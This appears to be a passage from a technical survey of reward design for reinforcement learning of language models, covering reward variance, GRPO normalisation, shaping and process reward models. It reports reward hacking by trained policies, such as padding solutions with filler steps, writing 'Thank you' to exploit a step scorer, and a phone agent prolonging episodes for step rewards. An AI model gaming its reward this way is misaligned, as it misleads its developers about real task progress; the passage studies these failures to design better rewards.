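$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{8L^2K^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

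$L$ is the maximum output length in tokens, and $K$ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the weights up to that time. $C$ is a number below 1 that depends on $\gamma$ and on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The average is taken over the training prompts, using the starting policy's outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

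The bound holds whichever reward is used to measure the rise of $\gamma$, including the true one. An earlier result showed that low reward variance makes the gradient small, but a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the weights stay near their starting point for a long time. During that time, the policy changes too little to improve much under any reward.

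The bound is numerically very loose. For outputs of up to 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is about 2.1 million, so the theorem is little help in estimating how long a real run takes. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity $K$ could also grow during training and offset the low variance. Most developers also train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every reward shrinks by the same factor, Adam largely undoes the change. Low variance on only some prompts is harder to undo, because the other prompts then dominate the update.

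A second theorem compares two reward models for training a policy with a separate logit for each output. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly, but its scores are all nearly equal, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly, but it gives a high score to one output that is much better than the policy's average and low scores to all the others. Training then takes time at most proportional to one over the starting probability of the good output.

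The inaccurate model can still train the policy well because it is right about the one output that the policy needs to learn. Its many errors are in how it orders low-scoring outputs. The theorem also doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful, since some reward models train a policy well and others train it badly at almost every level of accuracy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where only the top-ranked answer matters, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

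Which reward model works best also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both good outputs, but one reward model rewards only $y_1$ and another rewards only $y_2$. A policy that sometimes writes $y_1$ but almost never $y_2$ learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes $y_2$ but almost never $y_1$. No single ranking of the reward models is right for both policies, even though the policies can start with the same expected true reward.

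### A perfectly accurate reward that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM serving as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training prompts had answer pairs written by Pythia rather than taken from an existing dataset. A sixth was the true reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the order of the answers to every prompt. They then trained the policy with RLOO, using two outputs per prompt, so each output's credit was its score minus the other's.

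| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

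Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models even improved the policy more than the uncompressed true reward did. But with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy had a correlation of $-0.28$ when measured on the policy's own outputs and $-0.51$ when measured on the outputs in the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and one was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, which helps make the correlations for accuracy negative. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively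 correlated with improvement.

The variance column also shows how a pooled correlation would behave on real data. Razin and colleagues scaled each reward to a total variance of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts, so the reward variance in the table is also the share of the total variance that lies within prompts. For the true reward this share is 0.256, which means about three quarters of its variance comes from differences between prompts. A score that gave every output its prompt's average true reward would have a pooled correlation of about 0.86 with the true reward, but it would be useless for training.

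Multiplying every score by 0.001 would have changed nothing, because the scaling would have restored the original values. The slow run compressed the scores for only half the prompts, which left those prompts with almost no influence on the update. It therefore resembles training on half the data more than training on a uniformly flattened reward. It does show that accuracy can be entirely unaffected by this loss of influence.

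High reward variance isn't enough either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't increase correspondingly. The best reward model differed between policies, as the theory predicts.

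### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which seems to remove the problem. If four outputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their credits are $+1.34$, $+0.45$, $-0.45$ and $-1.34$. Dividing all four scores by 1,000 doesn't change the credits. In the formula for progress above, the division cancels $\operatorname{SD}(R)$ and leaves $\rho_{\text{within}}\cdot\operatorname{SD}(R^*)/n$, so only the within-group agreement and the spread of true outcomes matter.

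By this reasoning, the compressed reward in the Pythia experiment should train a policy almost as well as the true reward under GRPO. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so extremely small spreads still lose some influence. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, because they used GRPO only to compare public reward models. Their theorem describes training on a reward that isn't divided by its standard deviation, so low variance is a weaker objection to a signal that GRPO will rescale.

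But GRPO can only undo compression that affects all the scores in a group equally. Suppose the scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10. They may rank the outputs perfectly, but the credits are $+0.60$, $+0.58$, $+0.55$ and $-1.73$. The policy learns to avoid the worst output but learns almost nothing about which of the others is best, even if their true quality differs a lot.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also magnifies noise. Suppose a judge's scores within a group reflect real differences in quality with a standard deviation of 0.001, plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The within-group correlation with quality is then only about 0.10. Without the division, credits in this group would be around 0.01 in size, and groups with clearer differences would outweigh it. The division scales them up to around 1, so the group counts as much as one with reliable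 scores. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the rewards by a large constant also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. When they tried it in preliminary experiments, it didn't change the pattern of results.

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also changes how much each problem counts. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the expected gradient in a large group is $\nabla p$ without the division and $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. The multiplier is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$, so problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves gain weight relative to those of medium difficulty.

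When all the scores in a group are equal, every score minus the mean is zero, so the group adds nothing to the reward part of the update, however the scores are rescaled. If each of $G$ independent outputs is right with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight outputs, this happens in under 1% of groups at $p=0.5$ but in 66% at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$.

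### An accurate judge with nearly constant scores

Scores can also nearly tie when a reward model gives everything the policy writes almost the same high score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a probable case. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these decisions.

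Xie and colleagues compared judges based on Qwen3 language models of four sizes. Some judges wrote yes or no. Others, called probes, used a simple classifier to turn the model's internal activations into a probability. The fixed test had 300 science questions, each with a reference answer and an answer written by a 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels. The test measure, macro-F1, balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied criteria.

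Xie and colleagues then used five judges as GRPO rewards for the same starting policy, with four outputs per prompt. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new questions. The starting policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on the fixed test | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
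| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge produced the worst of the trained policies, and the least accurate produced the second best. Across the five judges, the rank correlation between judge accuracy and policy performance is $-0.5$. This estimate is uncertain because each policy comes from a single training run and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for the best and worst policies, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, barely overlap.

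Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four outputs per judge, taken at step 800 of training. The 8B probe gave an average reward of 1.000, with a mean within-group standard deviation of 0.0005. The mean deviation was 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the 8B judge that wrote verdicts. If GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation, as it usually does, differences of about 0.0005 affected the policy update as much as far larger ones would have. Differences that small probably did not reflect real differences in quality.

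The fixed test could easily miss this. Macro-F1 depends only on whether each probability falls above or below a threshold, so 0.96 and 0.9999 count the same. The test also compared answers from very different sources, whereas GRPO compares several attempts by one policy at the same question. The mismatch may also arise because Xie and colleagues fitted the probes used in training separately from those in the fixed test, on far fewer labelled answers, so the test scores don't describe exactly the same probes.

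It's also unclear whether the constant scores caused the poor result. The policy trained with the 8B probe still improved from 0.232 to 0.506, which a constant reward could not have achieved, so the scores must have varied earlier in training. By step 800 the policy may have learned to write whatever the probe scored highly. GPT-4o gave a 0 to one of its answers, which contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. If the policy had learned to exploit the probe, the uniform scores would be a result of training that had already gone wrong. Measuring the spread of scores on the starting policy's outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

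### A progress score that stayed at zero

Software repair is a clearer case because the lack of variation existed before training. A natural way to add detail to a pass-or-fail reward is to score a repair by the fraction of previously failing tests it makes pass. This score is a good measure of progress, needs no learned judge, and reaches 1 exactly when all those tests pass.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, checked whether rewarding the fraction of failing tests fixed would help on 48 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In two thirds of them only one test was failing, so the fraction could only be 0 or 1 and added nothing to the outcome reward. The remaining third allowed partial credit, but all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter policy scored 0. GRPO would have had no score differences to learn from, even if the score correlated well with true progress on a better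 programmer's repairs.

A sample of 156 attempts doesn't prove that the policy can never make partial progress. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 2% would be compatible with the result. At 2%, about one in seven groups of eight attempts would contain some progress. A long training run might find enough such groups to get started, but most of its computation would still produce no update.

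Li and Shi write the variance within a group, for an outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a progress score $\Phi$, as

$$\operatorname{Var}_G(O+\beta\Phi)=\operatorname{Var}_G(O)+\beta^2\operatorname{Var}_G(\Phi)+2\beta\operatorname{Cov}_G(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, only the middle term can be above zero, so the update depends on whether the attempts make different amounts of progress. The reward in a failed group is $\beta\Phi$, so if progress does differ, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$. A bonus that the developer meant to be minor then gets full weight. Li and Shi avoid this by normalising the progress credit separately.

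Li and Shi trained models to prove algebra problems in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs and tracks the remaining goals, and here the models could make partial progress. With the outcome reward alone, about 16 of 40 updates had no reward differences. Rewarding each reduction in the remaining goals eliminated such updates. With this progress reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after 4.4 training iterations on average, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward. Both versions ended near 100%, so the gain was in speed. A pilot run had suggested a larger gain, with the progress reward 2.4 times as fast, but the advantage reversed when Li and Shi repeated the identical set-up. Independent replication would be especially valuable because the paper is a preprint led by a company, Pine AI, and, according to its acknowledgements, a coding agent carried out the experiments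 and the writing under Li and Shi's direction.

Li and Shi mainly propose penalising bad actions that a program can detect, such as deleting files destructively. Even a weak policy takes some of these actions in some attempts, so the penalties usually make scores differ within a group. On a benchmark of shell tasks, adding penalties to the outcome reward cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while task success stayed at roughly 10%. Penalties without an outcome reward reduced success to zero in every run, because a policy can avoid all penalties by doing nothing.

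Differences between scores can therefore change a policy without bringing it closer to the true objective. In another test, Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and rewarded it for good habits such as running the tests. It made several times as many productive edits and test runs as before, while a model trained on the outcome alone hardly changed its behaviour. Both models solved essentially none of the tasks.

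## What goes wrong when value scores are added up as rewards

An offset shared by all the options at one state cancels out of the policy update. It no longer cancels if the reward signal includes it at every step, because training maximises the total reward over a solution and some solutions have more steps than others. A correlation compares scores with labels one at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many scores are added up in each solution.

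### How a constant becomes a payment for length

Suppose a solution has $T$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_T$, and training maximises their sum. Adding a constant $c$ to every score gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+c)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+cT$$

Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation changes, whatever the value of $c$. But a positive $c$ pays the policy for each extra step, and a negative $c$ charges for it. Take three attempts at the algebra problem:

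| Attempt | Steps | Score per step | Total | Total after subtracting 0.6 per step | Total after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rambling | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| One-line guess | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

All three versions of the scores have the same correlation with the reference values, but each ranks a different attempt first. The rambling attempt gets the highest total reward with the original scores, the sound solution does when 0.6 is subtracted from each score, and the guess does when 1 is subtracted.

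The constant fails to cancel because the policy's choices affect how many steps follow. A step's credit normally includes the rewards of all later steps, so adding $c$ to every score adds $c$ times the number of steps remaining. If every solution had the same length, this amount would be the same for all options and would cancel. But a policy can add steps by restating a line instead of solving the problem, and when $c$ is positive, it gets more credit for doing so.

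The same problem occurs even when the scores equal the exact values. Suppose solution A passes through values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and reaches the correct answer, with a final value of 1. Solution B spends ten steps at 0.6 and reaches a wrong answer, with a final value of 0. The summed values are 2.9 for A and 6.0 for B, so training would favour the wrong solution.

The same problem arises beyond this example. Under the current policy, the average change in value from one step to the next is zero, because the advantages at each state average to zero. If every solution takes $N$ steps, the expected sum of exact values is therefore $N$ times the starting value. A policy that learns to write twice as many steps without solving more problems doubles this expected sum.

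Rewarding the *change* in value at each step avoids this. If both solutions start from a value of 0.5, the changes for A are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to $+0.5$. The changes for B are 0.1, then nine zeros for the repeated steps, then $-0.6$ at the end, which add up to $-0.5$.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out the general rule in 1999, under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply it to language models. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new reward is

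$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. Any policy that is optimal under $R'$ is guaranteed to be optimal under $R$ too.

The proof adds up the extra terms over a solution that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$:

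$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If all finished solutions have a potential of 0, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy can't influence the starting state, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This holds even if $\Phi$ estimates value badly.

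The argument needs several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state.
- The shaping term uses the same discount as the total that training maximises. If the term uses $\gamma=0.9$ but training adds up rewards without discounting, a step that leaves the potential at 0.6 earns $0.9\times0.6-0.6=-0.06$, which is a charge for length.
- Episodes end, or $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits.
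- All final states have the same potential.

Developers can easily break the last condition. In the example with A and B, the final potential was the true outcome, so shaping only added a harmless second copy of the outcome reward. But if the final potential is a reward model's score for the finished solution, the policy can raise its total by writing endings that the model scores too highly. If the model gave B's wrong answer a final score of 0.9, B's changes would add up to $+0.4$, nearly as much as A's.

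The reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes irreparably wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't already. The potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that nothing has gone wrong so far, and the reward for each step is the change in potential, $\log(1-h(t))$. These rewards are never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total. But the total is the logarithm of the model's own estimate that the finished solution is right. Without an answer checker, it is only as trustworthy as that estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that training on this total matched training on checked answers.

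The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. If a step's credit is the undiscounted sum of all later rewards and the final potential is 0, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the credit, where $s_t$ is the state before the step. Like any other baseline, this term doesn't change the expected update, only its noise. Setting $\Phi$ to the policy's value function reduces the noise, but PPO already subtracts an estimate of that function. A poor potential can increase the noise. In GRPO with one total per solution, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from every solution in the group, so it has no effect.

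### Progress as judged by a different policy

A method can do more than reduce noise only if its step rewards change the expected update. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with advantages computed under a second policy, called the *prover*.

One argument against using values as step rewards comes from beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. In one example, a step from a promising state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a less promising state raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step because it started from a better state. Ranking by advantage, the change in the chance of success, would avoid this.

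But the policy's own advantages add nothing new in reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues give each step the credit

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight. If $\mu=\pi$, the credit equals $(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$ plus a number that depends only on the state. The expected update then has the same direction as with the outcome reward alone.

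A prover that is much too weak fails after almost every step, so its advantages are all close to zero. The advantages of a prover that is much too strong are also close to zero, because it succeeds after almost every step, including useless ones. Suppose the policy's chances of success after two possible steps are 0.1 and 0.3. A prover that tries $K$ times and keeps a correct answer if it finds one has a success rate of $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. With $K=4$, the rates are 0.34 and 0.76, so the gap between the steps grows from 0.20 to 0.42. With $K=32$, the rates are 0.97 and almost 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

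Strong provers are even worse when their values, rather than their advantages, serve as rewards. A strong prover can solve the problem just as well after the policy restates the question, so the restatement gets a high value. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on such values, the policies learned only to restate the question.

Setlur and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages over the policy's own steps, and falls if the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. A weak prover can therefore help a stronger policy, as long as its advantages distinguish between the policy's steps. The theorem assumes exact values and a separate logit for every action. In that idealised setting, advantages and values give identical updates, as Setlur and colleagues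 acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't support the preference for advantages over values.

The same pattern appears in an artificial task where a policy has to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. A policy that started at strength 5 reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations when trained with a prover of strength 10, while training with the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped.

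Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's advantages on maths problems, then used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 percentage points respectively, over 7 points more than with the outcome reward alone (the paper's abstract says over 6). Training also reached the same accuracy five to six times faster, but that comparison leaves out the continuations needed to train the advantage predictor. Counting this kind of overhead reversed the ranking in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both soon overtook it.

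These prover advantages don't have the shaping guarantee. If a step's credit included all later advantages, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's value of the current state, and the prover would not affect the direction of the expected update. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by giving each step only its own advantage. This keeps the policy from gaining reward by repeating steps and lets the prover influence the policy, but it can also teach the policy steps that work better for the prover than for the policy. The theorem includes a bound on disagreement for this reason.

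### Paying for filler

Many earlier methods added a process reward model's scores to the outcome reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (Jiaxuan Gao led this work; Leo Gao led the experiments with gold and proxy reward models.) Jiaxuan Gao's team trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained the process reward model on hard Monte Carlo labels, with eight continuations per step. The policy received 5 points for a correct final answer, plus each step's score, which was at most 1.

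The policy learned to increase its total reward by writing more steps. In one solution, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and a long run of filler followed, with single-word steps such as "ready" or "nothing". The filler steps shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each score above zero added to the total, which came to about 146. A correlation check would have counted these scores in the reward model's favour, because the model ranked the filler far below the real work.

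| Reward added to the one for correct answers | Accuracy with the most likely tokens (%) | Accuracy with sampled tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Process reward, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised process reward, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised process reward, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
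| Process reward with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Process reward with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Process reward with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the damage. Subtracting the average step score cancels any constant, but every above-average step still raises a solution's total. Subtracting a fixed amount per step didn't solve the problem either. When Gao and colleagues added repetitions of a middle step to a solution, its total was still higher than the original's. Dividing each solution's total by its number of steps failed in another test, where repeating the final answer enough times raised the average.

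Their *Clip* repair replaces each score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it cost something, so no amount of padding can raise the total. But the policy can still save by leaving out difficult steps that would score badly, and only the reward for correct answers discourages this. Clip also discards all differences between scores above the threshold.

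The *Delta* repair subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards are

$$r_k-r_{k+1}\ \text{ for }k<K-1,\qquad r_{K-1}\ \text{ for }k=K-1,\qquad 0\ \text{ for }k=K$$

Adding these up from step $k$ onwards leaves only $r_k$, so later steps can't increase an earlier step's credit. Potential-based shaping does the reverse, subtracting the earlier score from the later one. Its sum leaves the potential of the state *before* the step, which cancels from the expected update. The score that Delta leaves is for the state *after* the step, and it affects the update because it depends on what the policy wrote.

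If the scores were exact values, Delta would assign the correct credit, because $r_k$ would be the action value of step $k$. Values do harm only when they are added up as rewards, not when each is used as the credit for its own step. A real reward model's scores contain errors, and Delta does not remove them. A trivial but correct step that scores 0.97 still gets more credit than a necessary but risky step that scores 0.80.

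Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the process reward then added little. When the model always chose the most likely token, Clip and Delta together scored 0.9 points higher than using only the reward for correct answers. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.65 points on MATH's 5,000 test problems. On five other Qwen models, the difference ranged from $-0.4$ to $+0.7$ points. When tokens were sampled instead, the combination was ahead on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points on the five larger or more specialised ones.

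### Counting only the worst step

A better reward model doesn't make it safe to sum the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on PRM800K's human labels that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, above the previous published best of 56.5. When they used its summed scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

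One wrong solution from training shows how the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Its first three steps described a plan, and the other six tried to carry it out, with several errors. Under summation, the planning steps got credits of $+2.54$, $+1.57$ and $+0.82$. All six solving steps got negative credits, even one that the reward model had scored at 0.90, because later errors also counted toward its credit.

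ProcessBench can't reveal this because it only tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most training methods instead add up the same model's step scores as rewards. The paper proposes using the reward model only for the task the benchmarks test, which is finding the first error. If a solution is wrong, the method gives one fixed bonus for the steps before that error, however many there are. This stops the policy from collecting a separate reward for each step, but if the reward model misses an error, bad reasoning still earns credit.

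They argue that these correct beginnings are worth rewarding. On 8 of 30 questions from the AIME 2025 competition, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, the model wrote 32 continuations from each such beginning, or up to 1,024 further attempts per question, so some of the successes may have come from the extra attempts alone.

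The repair in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring of $n$ steps, the credit before subtracting a baseline is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Cheng and colleagues approximate this by multiplying each score by a weight and then adding up the results as usual:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\kappa}}\,r_i$$

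The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest step score, however long the solution is. At the setting used in training, $\kappa=0.1$, the lowest scores get most of the weight. In the solution with the plan, even the milder setting of $\kappa=1$ made all nine credits negative and put the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

With this change, training on process rewards alone reached an average accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for checked answers alone, and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the steps. But using the minimum creates a new incentive to write very short outputs, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. In every run that used only process rewards, the policy eventually learned to exploit the reward model. In one run, from step 270, the process reward rose while the rate of correct answers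 fell sharply. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the reward model, which scores a step without information about whether anything follows it.

Checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the run stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three kinds of training averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. The result is therefore stronger evidence that checked answers stabilise training than that they make the final policy more accurate.

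The combination was also not stable in every setting. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Within the previous five updates, the policy had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the process reward model, whose training data contained no such patterns, didn't penalise them.

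### A phone agent that put off finishing

The incentive to take more steps also appears outside maths. In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at Apple to operate iPhone apps. A language-model judge gave 1 point for each step that made progress, and completing the task earned 10 points. Failed steps carried no penalty, and an episode could last up to 30 steps.

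An agent that finished a task in 6 approved steps would get 16 points, while one that took 17 approved steps without finishing would get 17. The agent learned to prolong its episodes to collect step rewards. Duan and colleagues do not report how much longer the episodes became.

They changed the credit for a step at time $t$ to

$$R_T+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-t}r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the judge's score for a step and $R_T$ is the final reward, now 2 points for success. Halving the weight of each later step keeps the step rewards in any credit below $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, so an endless episode can't earn more from them than a success is worth. The final reward keeps its full weight, so early steps in a long but successful episode still get credit for the success.

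Discounting doesn't entirely remove the incentive to delay. An agent that finishes with one more approved step gets a credit of 3 for that step. If it instead takes a long detour of approved steps before finishing, the first of those steps gets nearly 4. The new reward deducts 2 points for continuing after the task is complete, but this penalty doesn't apply to detours before completion. Preventing those depends on the judge recognising that they make no progress.

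The new version completed 32.4% of tasks on a benchmark of real iPhone apps, compared with 21.6% for training on the final reward alone. On a benchmark of Android apps, the rates were 32.8% and 19.8%, but on one with synthetic iPhone apps the new version did worse, completing 2.3% compared with 7.5%. These results show that step rewards can help. They don't show that discounting fixed the delays, because Duan and colleagues also added penalties, reduced the weight of success and switched from GRPO to PPO, and didn't test the changes separately.

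### Longer answers with nothing to add up

A policy can also gain reward by writing longer solutions when each solution gets only one score. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-billion-parameter language model to score the reasoning in each whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. When this score was the GRPO reward for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench first rose to 44.0%. From about step 300, the solutions grew much longer and accuracy began to fall. Between steps 600 and 700, it dropped from 29.6% to 2.4%, while the training reward reached its maximum of 1.

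There were no step scores to add up here, so subtracting a constant or rewarding changes in value would not have helped. The problem was the judge's preference for answers that looked thorough. Multiplying its score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, hardly better than the 46.3% from rewarding correctness alone. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference between their rewards dominates GRPO's normalisation, so differences in reasoning have little effect.

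PAPO normalises the rewards for correctness and reasoning separately, then adds the results. It assigns credit for correctness by comparing all the solutions in a group, and credit for reasoning by comparing only the correct ones. Wrong solutions get no credit for reasoning. Accuracy reached 51.3%, compared with 49.6% when the reasoning score was normalised over the whole group, so most of the improvement came from separating the two rewards. When training used checked answers alone, 69% of the samples eventually got no credit because their groups were tied, compared with 44% under PAPO.

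The repair stops wrong solutions from earning credit through verbosity, but the judge's bias toward length still affects the rewards for correct ones. Separate normalisation can amplify this bias. Suppose six of eight solutions are correct and the judge gives five of them 1 and the other 0.5. The solution with 0.5 gets $+0.58$ for its correct answer and $-2.24$ for its reasoning, a total of $-1.66$. The two wrong solutions get $-1.73$ each. If the judge deducted the half point only because the solution was brief, training would discourage a concise correct answer almost as strongly as a wrong one.

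## Step rewards that match the reference and still train poorly

The judges and reward models in the previous section made mistakes that a policy could exploit, so more accurate scores might have prevented the problem. Singh and colleagues tested this directly by using Monte Carlo labels themselves as the reward. The policy in training writes the continuations that determine the labels, so the labels always describe the current policy. If such a reward trains badly, poor agreement with the reference values isn't the reason.

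### A reward made of reference labels

The method cuts each solution at five fixed token positions and has the policy finish it $k$ times from each cut, with $k=4$ in the main version. This gives a soft Monte Carlo label $\hat V_i$ for cut $i$. Each token between two cuts then gets the credit

$$c=A_g+(\hat V_i-\hat V_{i-1})$$

where $A_g$ is the solution's ordinary GRPO credit. If three of four continuations succeed from one cut and one of four from the next, the tokens in between lose 0.5. No segment gets credit for later changes in value.

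The four-continuation labels are good. With Qwen2.5-1.5B before training, the true values at 29,875 cuts had a variance of 0.076, and the labels' squared error averaged 0.010. The reliability formula gives a pooled correlation of about 0.94 between the labels and the true values.

Even so, the reward adds little new information. As in Setlur and colleagues' method when the prover is the policy itself, the step credit can only make the update less noisy, except that it may also change how GRPO weights problems relative to each other when it divides by the standard deviation.

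### Two recipes

Singh and colleagues trained policies on this reward under two recipes, whose results need separate readings.

| | Equal-iteration study | Matched-compute studies |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| End of training | After 32 updates | When a token budget runs out |
| Step credit | Centred within each solution, normalised, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ | Added unchanged |
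| Accuracy measured on | Answers made of the most likely tokens | Sampled answers |

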